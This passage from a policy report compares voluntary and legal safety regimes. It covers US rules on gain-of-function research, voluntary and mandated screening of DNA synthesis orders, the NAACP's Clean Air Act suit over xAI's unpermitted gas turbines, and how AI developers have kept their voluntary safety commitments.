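None of the four products could spread an infection between people. USDA could hold ProdiGene's soybeans in a storage facility and destroy them, and food companies could recall taco shells. An escaped virus could be harder to contain. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new infections in the tenth round. The Scotts grass is a mild example of the same problem, since an organism that reproduces may be impossible to recall even when everyone knows who released it.

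The low harm from engineered crops is therefore no evidence that an escaped pathogen would do little harm. The high rate of escape doesn't carry over directly either, because laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, unlike fields, have sealed rooms and filtered air. The cases are better evidence of how companies behave. Companies misread rules, missed volunteer plants and relied on other people to keep crops apart, and the same kinds of mistake can happen in a laboratory.

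Private lawsuits would also do less to deter releases that could cause an outbreak. Rice farmers were able to identify the owner of the gene, show a loss in dollars and collect from a very large company. An outbreak might leave no clear evidence of its source, and its cost could exceed the assets of any firm. USDA already faced a smaller version of this problem with ProdiGene, and required the company to set up a $1 million trust fund to prove it could pay.

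### Research outside the rules in 2026

Fifty years after the first guidelines, US rules on laboratory biology still depend heavily on who funds the work. Regardless of funding, private laboratories must follow federal regulations on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and companies need approval to sell drugs or engineered pesticides. But a company that takes no federal money and works with unlisted organisms can do much of its early research without following the NIH guidelines, unless a local law requires it to.

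In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes making a biological agent more harmful, transmissible or resistant to treatment when this could have serious consequences for society. The policy binds researchers and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences. If someone else pays for such work, they only have to report it to the government, though the policy strongly encourages them to stop. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight. If they don't, they may become ineligible for federal money later, but this matters little to a company that doesn't want any. The policy also places few restrictions on purely computational design of new biological agents.

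Agencies are due to put the policy into effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM, formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the policy's broad categories could obstruct research needed to respond to outbreaks. Applying the same definitions to private companies would create the same risk for their research.

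In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH separately proposes to replace its old guidelines, which cover engineered genetic material, with a policy covering all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, including natural pathogens. The new policy would still apply only to institutions with NIH funding, and NIH is asking how to encourage other institutions to comply voluntarily. Comments close on 19 October 2026.

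Closing the gap would take an act of Congress. According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities requires a new statute. The policy assigns a group of federal agencies to explore measures for privately funded work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* likewise calls on Congress to require screening of DNA orders beyond federally funded science.

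## DNA synthesis companies and the voluntary screening of orders

No federal law requires American companies to screen all the DNA they sell, but the largest suppliers have voluntarily screened their orders for years. A customer sends a genetic sequence online, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Orders range from short strands, called oligonucleotides, to whole genes. Some manufacturers also sell benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms, and the US makes 30% to 40% of the world's purchases.

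Nearly all of this DNA goes into ordinary work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. But it is dual-use, because it could also help someone obtain a dangerous virus without a live sample. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, in New York, produced infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that one of the scientists said he meant the work as a warning about terrorism. Refusing every order related to a dangerous pathogen would be safe, but it would turn away vaccine developers, who often need such sequences. A supplier therefore has to consider who is placing an order as well as what they want.

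### What a company checks

To screen an order, the company first compares the sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. A match is called a sequence of concern. Staff then check the customer's identity, institution and purpose, and decide whether to fill the order.

Software can do most of the sequence screening, but assessing the customer takes judgment. A match to a dangerous sequence doesn't show that the customer is dangerous. Short sequences also produce more false alarms because they resemble harmless DNA more often, which is one reason screening rules usually set a minimum length.

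### A consortium without a legal duty

Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier, was among the first to screen. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try out software that compared orders with a list of regulated pathogens. Many other companies did not screen, or did so only sometimes. In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was 78 DNA letters long, far too short to make a virus, since the whole genome has about 185,000, but the story embarrassed the industry.

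That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a group to agree on common practices. Epstein and colleagues report that the founders wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation. They disliked a 2004 law that made it a crime to synthesise smallpox without permission, because it defined smallpox so broadly that it might have covered the virus used in the vaccine. The group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

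In 2009 the industry nearly adopted a weaker screening standard. An association of German companies was finishing a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a prepared list instead. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two firms had dropped the proposal by September.

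In November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to a common protocol for screening both sequences and customers. No law required this, and they acted before a disaster, whereas chemical makers and nuclear operators acted only after one. The consortium is good evidence against the prediction that companies will be reckless wherever the rules are weak.

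But the founders knew that the government was watching. A federal working group had been studying the issue since June 2007. In the IGSC's founding press release, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, an executive mentioned more than three years of consultation with the FBI and other agencies. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch. The companies acted before any law required them to, but at a time when such a law was possible, and it's hard to tell how much they would have done if officials had shown no interest.

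### Guidance that nobody had to follow

HHS issued the final version in October 2010 as *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. It recommended, but did not require, that suppliers screen sequences and customers. A federal advisory board had proposed mandatory standards in 2006 and suggested that recipients of federal research money buy only from suppliers that met them. The working group preferred voluntary guidance because officials could revise it as the science advanced, and because it required no new regulatory apparatus. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* made a similar case for "soft" governance, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change.

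This was a reasonable argument about a young technology, but the government made little use of the flexibility. HHS did not finish revising the guidance until 2023, thirteen years later. The revised guidance covered more of the market but was still voluntary. According to ASPR's official summary, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, HHS asks suppliers and resellers to verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, all parties to keep records, and makers of benchtop machines to check sequences before the machines produce them.

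### Market share and actual screening

GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, reported at the consortium's launch that the five founding companies made 80% of all synthesised genes. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Members have since included large Chinese suppliers such as BGI, although China has no national policy on screening. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts the consortium's share at roughly 80% of the industry, while AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that it represents a majority of the world's gene synthesis capacity. "A majority" is the safer estimate because the sources don't all measure the same thing. Genes are also only part of the DNA market, which includes a large trade in shorter strands.

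Even an accurate market share would measure how much of the market has promised to screen, not how well those companies do it. A company must demonstrate its screening when it joins the consortium, but EBRC found that the consortium did not require another test afterwards. INPO, by contrast, keeps reinspecting its members' nuclear plants. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that there is no agreed way to verify a supplier's claims and calls actual practice highly uneven.

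Nearly all the suppliers tested in a 2024 study shipped material that they should have questioned. Some industry leaders now call the voluntary system inadequate. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, describes it as "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He says responsible companies agree that it is insufficient, and he wants national standards with penalties for suppliers that ignore them.

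### Why careful companies are at a disadvantage

Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. The average cost can be small. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a figure of £0.95 per order for checking customers who buy gene-length DNA. But the same paper calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. The average can mislead because most orders probably need little attention, while a few take up hours of an expert's time.

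As DNA prices fall, screening takes up a larger share of the price of each order. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KBIA, a Missouri radio station, that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Suppose the software costs $1 per order, and one order in a hundred needs two hours of review by an expert who costs $100 an hour. The review adds an average of $2 per order, so screening costs $3 in total, which is 1% of the price of a $300 order but 10% of the price of a $30 one. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner.

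The benefit of screening goes mostly to people who have never bought any DNA, so an outbreak would be a very large externality. In the deterrence condition, a supplier that skips screening gains the money it saves plus the revenue from orders it would otherwise have refused. Its expected penalty is small because an outbreak may be hard to trace to an order, and a supplier that had broken no law could dispute its liability. Epstein and colleagues note that checking customers protects a company from liability for a rare malicious buyer, so companies still have a weak incentive to screen.

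A careful company also can't protect the public alone, because a customer it refuses can try another supplier that doesn't screen orders. Companies with 80% of the market may therefore stop much less than 80% of dangerous orders. By contrast, if factories responsible for 80% of an industry's pollution cut their emissions by half, the total falls by 40% even if the other factories change nothing.

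Voluntary screening may still stop some dangerous orders even if not every supplier does it, because a buyer may not know which suppliers screen, and each attempt risks a report to the police. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argue in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for keeping buyers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. They also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

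It would help if companies could warn one another about a customer they had refused, but confidentiality makes this difficult. A sequence can be a valuable trade secret. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers generally promise in their contracts not to share a customer's sequences or identity with outsiders, and that some consider these promises critical to their business.

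### From a funding condition to a new policy

The US government first tried to make screening binding through its research budget. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The suppliers would attest that they complied. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due on 26 April 2025 and covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A second stage, due in October 2026, would have lowered the threshold to 50.

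On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order called for stronger enforcement and for ways to cover research that receives no federal funding, but it weakened the existing framework in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the order for leaving the framework's status uncertain.

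The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must do the following:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified
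- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems instead of relying on companies' own assurances. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to comply. A company that sells $10 million of DNA a year to federally funded laboratories would risk all of those sales by refusing to screen. Gronvall had recommended such a condition to KBIA because it would turn screening from a burden into an advantage.

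A supplier that sells only to private customers doesn't get this advantage. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but cannot make them. A later president could also revise it without congressional approval.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but he doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall noted that the rule on benchtop machines doesn't cover those already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines, but they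 don't have to.

Most screening checks orders for resemblance to known pathogens, so it is less reliable for sequences that AI has helped to design. Monrad and colleagues, who strongly support screening, concede that it could become less robust than they had hoped. That is a reason to update the standards regularly and keep other safeguards. Voluntary screening has the same technical problem, so this doesn't strengthen the case for it.

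### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only Congress can close the gap for privately funded buyers across the US. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, co-sponsored by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bipartisan bill. In mid-November 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January. Legislators in California and New York have also proposed state screening laws.

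| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | White House policy | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 |
| US | Senate bill | Gene synthesis companies | Introduced January 2026, not enacted |
| EU | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
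| UK | Screening guidance | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over other provisions |

Under the EU proposal, member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue, Mehta and Hopkins report. The Senate bill's civil penalties would reach $750,000 for a company, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The European maximum for a single fine is higher for any company with more than $15 million in revenue. The UK has no comparable means of enforcement.

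Foreign companies would have to meet American rules to sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The other half would still depend on other governments and on voluntary screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, point out that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

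### Why the companies want a law

Several companies have asked for binding rules. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology firms, endorsed earlier screening bills. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling on Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement by one of the letter's organisers, lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories.

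Self-interest explains part of this. A company that already screens would pay little extra under a mandate, while its cheaper competitors would have to start paying. Gammack acknowledges that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. Large companies can also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the large ones. Part of their remedy is public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier could buy a system instead of building one.

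The companies that have practised voluntary screening the longest say that it penalises careful firms and lets careless ones undercut them. Their motive for saying so doesn't make the claim wrong, and they have less reason than most critics to exaggerate the weakness of a system they created. Their claim is close to the weak version of the argument against trusting companies, and it comes from the companies with the best record. Their example shows that a profit-seeking firm may accept a cost to protect strangers, but not that its competitors will do the same.

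A law would need more than a general duty to screen. Gammack argues that without audits and penalties, such a duty would in effect be voluntary. Even audits may not be enough if they check only management systems, as those in the chemical industry do. NIST's planned tests would be more demanding because they would check whether a supplier catches dangerous orders. But the November policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding".

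## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The DNA suppliers voluntarily accepted a cost, but the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses the frontier AI developer xAI of avoiding one that the law required. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. It has run dozens of gas turbines without air pollution permits to power its data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. A federal judge has rejected xAI's main defence, but no court has decided whether it broke the law.

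### Why xAI generated its own power

Musk has said that Colossus 2, one of the data centres, will hold about 1.2 million Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Head Topics' *NAACP Sues xAI Over Gas Turbines in Black Neighborhoods*, an aggregator's summary of other reporting, states that the local grid could not supply enough electricity. Large turbines for a permanent power station are also scarce. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some of them at more than five years.

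Smaller turbines on trailers were available much sooner. A developer earns nothing from chips it cannot power, and if it waits for the grid, it may fall behind rivals that are also building fast. xAI claimed on its website that construction was "outpacing every estimate".

### Memphis

The first data centre, Colossus 1, stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), 16 turbines powered the data centre by August 2024, and xAI had installed 35 by the end of March 2025, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. xAI relied on a local exemption for equipment in place for less than a year.

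On 2 July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The permit limits the site to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, gases that form smog and irritate the lungs. The NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit, and xAI replied that it was following all the rules and that the appeal was "politically driven" (Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025)).

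By then xAI had been generating power in Memphis for almost a year. The NAACP alleges that Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done there.

### Southaven

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from Colossus 2, which is just across the state line. On 25 July Mayo told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that xAI planned to install turbines there and believed it needed no permits to do so. The department agreed four days later, and the first three turbines were on site by 1 August.

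The number of turbines then grew quickly, so published counts differ. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) gives the highest count.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | NAACP, from emails by xAI's consultant |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| 7 April 2026 | at least 27 | NAACP, from satellite photographs |
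| July 2026 | 59 | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | 69 | Mississippi Today |

In April 2026, the 27 turbines had a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. According to Head Topics, Reuters reported that the later figure of 59 turbines was about double what xAI had publicly acknowledged.

The NAACP estimates that each year the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. As the plant grew, the NAACP raised its estimates of potential emissions to more than 5,000, 400 and 47 tons. The court has made no finding on these estimates. The NAACP says some members spend less time outdoors because they fear the pollution, but it does not identify anyone the turbines have made ill.

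xAI did install some pollution controls. Fourteen of the 27 turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which uses a chemical reaction to remove most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The other 13 relied on water injection, which the NAACP considers inadequate.

The permanent plant that xAI is building on the same site gives some idea of what a permit would have changed. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 turbines there, with a capacity of 1,200 megawatts and a limit of 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year:

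Temporary plant, as the NAACP estimates it: 1,700 ÷ 495 ≈ 3.4 tons per megawatt

Permanent plant, at its legal limit: 423 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 0.35 tons per megawatt

The permanent plant may emit only about a tenth as much per megawatt of capacity. This comparison depends on the NAACP's estimate, but it suggests that the missing permit was more than a formality.

### Mobile or stationary

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. A plant like this one counts as major if it can emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The permit must require the best available control technology, which regulators determine case by case. Cars, trucks and other mobile sources come under separate rules and don't need such permits.

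Mississippi's regulator decided the turbines were mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because each would leave within 12 months. The NAACP replies that the state's federally approved clean air plan has no exemption for temporary equipment. It also cites a federal standard for gas turbines, which defines a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself and nobody intends to move it while it is working. The standard expressly allows a stationary turbine to sit on a vehicle.

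In January 2026, EPA took the position that such turbines need permits before they run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP. Neither EPA nor Mississippi sued xAI.

### The citizen suit

The Clean Air Act lets private people bring a citizen suit against a company that violates emission rules or builds a major source of air pollution without a permit. For most violations, the plaintiffs must first give 60 days' notice. They cannot sue if EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" a civil case over the same violation.

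The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued xAI and MZX Tech 60 days later, on 14 April. It claimed that the companies had built and run the plant without a state permit or the federal permit for a major source, and had broken the rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. It asked for civil penalties and an order to stop the turbines until they had permits. On 6 May, NAACP (2026) announced that it had also requested a preliminary injunction to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued.

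In June the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the department argued that the Clean Air Act does not let private plaintiffs seek relief that "governmental enforcers choose to forgo". It said that reading the law otherwise would raise grave constitutional problems, because Article II gives executive power to the president.

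The Justice Department also argued that the lawsuit threatened national security. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting, and the government acknowledged that the military had used the model in operations in Iran. In July the department added that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, supported its motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). Six months earlier, the EPA had disagreed with xAI about whether such turbines needed permits.

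The government's position has some merit, because elected officials answer to voters for how they balance clean air against defence and a private organisation does not. But Congress created citizen suits for cases in which officials fail to act. The rule against suing while the government is prosecuting would also have little purpose if the government could end any suit it disliked. *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, noted that no court had adopted the department's central argument, which also departed from the government's past positions.

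### The October rulings and what followed

On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the law. She did not consider the national security concerns relevant to whether the government could end the suit.

On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that citizen suits were unconstitutional, and she ruled against it on all three points. She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI the turbines were exempt but held that the court did not have to follow the state's interpretation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*.

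The second ruling settles a question of law in the NAACP's favour, at least in Brown's court. It does not establish how much the turbines emitted or whether xAI is liable. The request for an injunction was still pending in November, about six months after the NAACP made it.

Mississippi's regulator has not changed its position. It said that it was not a party to the case, that the order did not bind it and that the ruling could be appealed (La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). The regulator had already let some turbines stay five months past the original 12 months because the permanent plant was late. xAI has said it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027.

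On 30 November, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported that the government had asked Brown to let it appeal. The outcome could affect many other polluters. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizen suits, and Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* suggests that the government's reasoning could extend to several of them.

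### Fines against the value of speed

The maximum federal penalty is $124,426 per day for each violation. The NAACP treats the plant as a single source of pollution, so adding turbines does not multiply the penalty. If the court found one violation from 1 August 2025 until the day of the complaint, the most it could impose for that period would be:

$124,426 × 256 days ≈ $31.9 million

The next table extends the calculation to show the penalty if each of the three claims counts as a separate daily violation. The last column gives this larger penalty as a share of the $20 billion investment xAI has announced in Southaven.

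| From 1 August 2025 until | Days | One violation | Three violations | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, 14 April 2026 | 256 | $31.9 million | $95.6 million | 0.5% |
| Second ruling, 30 October 2026 | 455 | $56.6 million | $169.8 million | 0.8% |
| Planned removal, end of July 2027 | 729 | $90.7 million | $272.1 million | 1.4% |

A judge can impose less than these maximums. The $20 billion is only a guide to the project's scale. La Nación gives it as the figure for a new data centre in Southaven, but the turbines power Colossus 2 in Memphis. The figure is also the amount xAI is spending, whereas the gain in the deterrence condition is the value of getting power sooner.

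xAI has not published that value, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of it. Suppose a company has spent $20 billion on a data centre and could earn 8% a year on the money elsewhere. Every day the building stands idle costs it about $4.4 million, roughly 12 times the maximum daily penalty for three violations. Such a company would gain by starting without a permit even if it were certain to pay the full fine.

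This result comes from the fines being small compared with the cost of waiting. Low odds of detection, which were so important in DuPont's case, have little to do with it. Anyone with an aircraft and a thermal camera could see the turbines running, and the NAACP sued within nine months.

An injunction would be a much stronger deterrent, because it would impose the delay that the company wanted to avoid. Hausman made a similar point about nuclear plants, whose owners had more to lose from a shutdown after deregulation. But if the courts don't grant an injunction until the summer of 2027, the turbines may already be gone, after supplying power for most of two years.

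### xAI's defence

xAI asked the state regulator before the turbines arrived and received a written answer in its favour. Advanced Genetic Sciences, by contrast, injected its bacteria into trees without consulting EPA. Companies have to be able to rely on what regulators tell them, and Mississippi still maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. Governor Tate Reeves defended the decision in a letter that *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* describes. xAI also obtained permits for permanent equipment at both sites.

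This defence is strongest for the first few months. From January 2026 xAI had reason to know that EPA disagreed with Mississippi, and from February it knew that the NAACP intended to sue. It still went from 27 turbines to 69. It may have believed that the state was right, but it chose to expand before the question was settled.

In a separate matter, Mississippi's regulator has itself accused the company of starting work too soon. In August 2026 it sent MZX Tech two notices of violation for starting construction on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect rivers and drains from polluted runoff. Inspectors found no controls around the storm drains at one site. The company told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million and that it was cooperating with the regulator. The state's approval of the turbines is no defence to these accusations, which remain allegations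 until the two sides settle or a court rules.

### Relevance to the safety of AI models

The turbine dispute is fairly good evidence of how one frontier developer behaves when a permit would slow it down. It is weak evidence of how safe the company's models are, because a company could cut corners on construction and still be careful with its models, or the reverse. Gas turbines emit familiar pollutants that engineers know how to measure and control, and the dispute doesn't show how xAI tests Grok, what it would do if a test found a dangerous capability, or whether it will keep voluntary promises such as the White House accord on AI that it signed in September 2026.

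Toner told the Senate that launch dates determine how much safety work some AI companies do, and pressure to build quickly seems to have had a similar effect on xAI's permits. The NAACP could sue over the turbines under the Clean Air Act, but a citizen suit enforces an existing law, so it can't make up for the absence of binding safety rules on AI models.

The Justice Department's intervention may matter more for AI than the turbines do. A government that depends on a company's model has a reason to protect the company from anything that might interrupt access to it. The department cited the military's use of Grok to oppose a lawsuit about air pollution. It could make the same argument more directly against a lawsuit or regulator that tried to restrict the model itself.

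## What AI developers promised about safety, and what they kept

xAI was legally required to comply with the Clean Air Act, but the safety of AI models themselves has depended mostly on developers' voluntary promises. Developers kept some of these promises, including a few that required real sacrifices. But by mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped the promise that would require the largest sacrifice, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

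### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to have their models red-teamed, meaning attacked to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. The other promises covered rewards for people who report flaws, marks on AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

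*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

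The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators for this promise, so the five that scored anything could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%. The next weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, at 34%. This low score is odd, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed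 that they shared non-public information with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero because it chose, for good reasons, not to describe its security. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell whether companies acted differently because of the commitments. Responsible Care, the chemical makers' programme, had the same problem.

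### The Seoul commitments and the developers' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which risks would be too severe to accept. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

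Some signatories did not publish a full framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework in mid-2026. The index gave the French company Mistral, another signatory, an F for its framework and recommended that it publish a full one.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks and later expanded them. The frameworks are usually weakest in how they handle the decision to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its own Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI's framework sets thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about deployment.

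### The 2026 grades

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 and a C worth 2.

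The table sets some of these grades beside the scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Overall, 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
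| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | did not sign | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | F (0.33) | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. The experts considered the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

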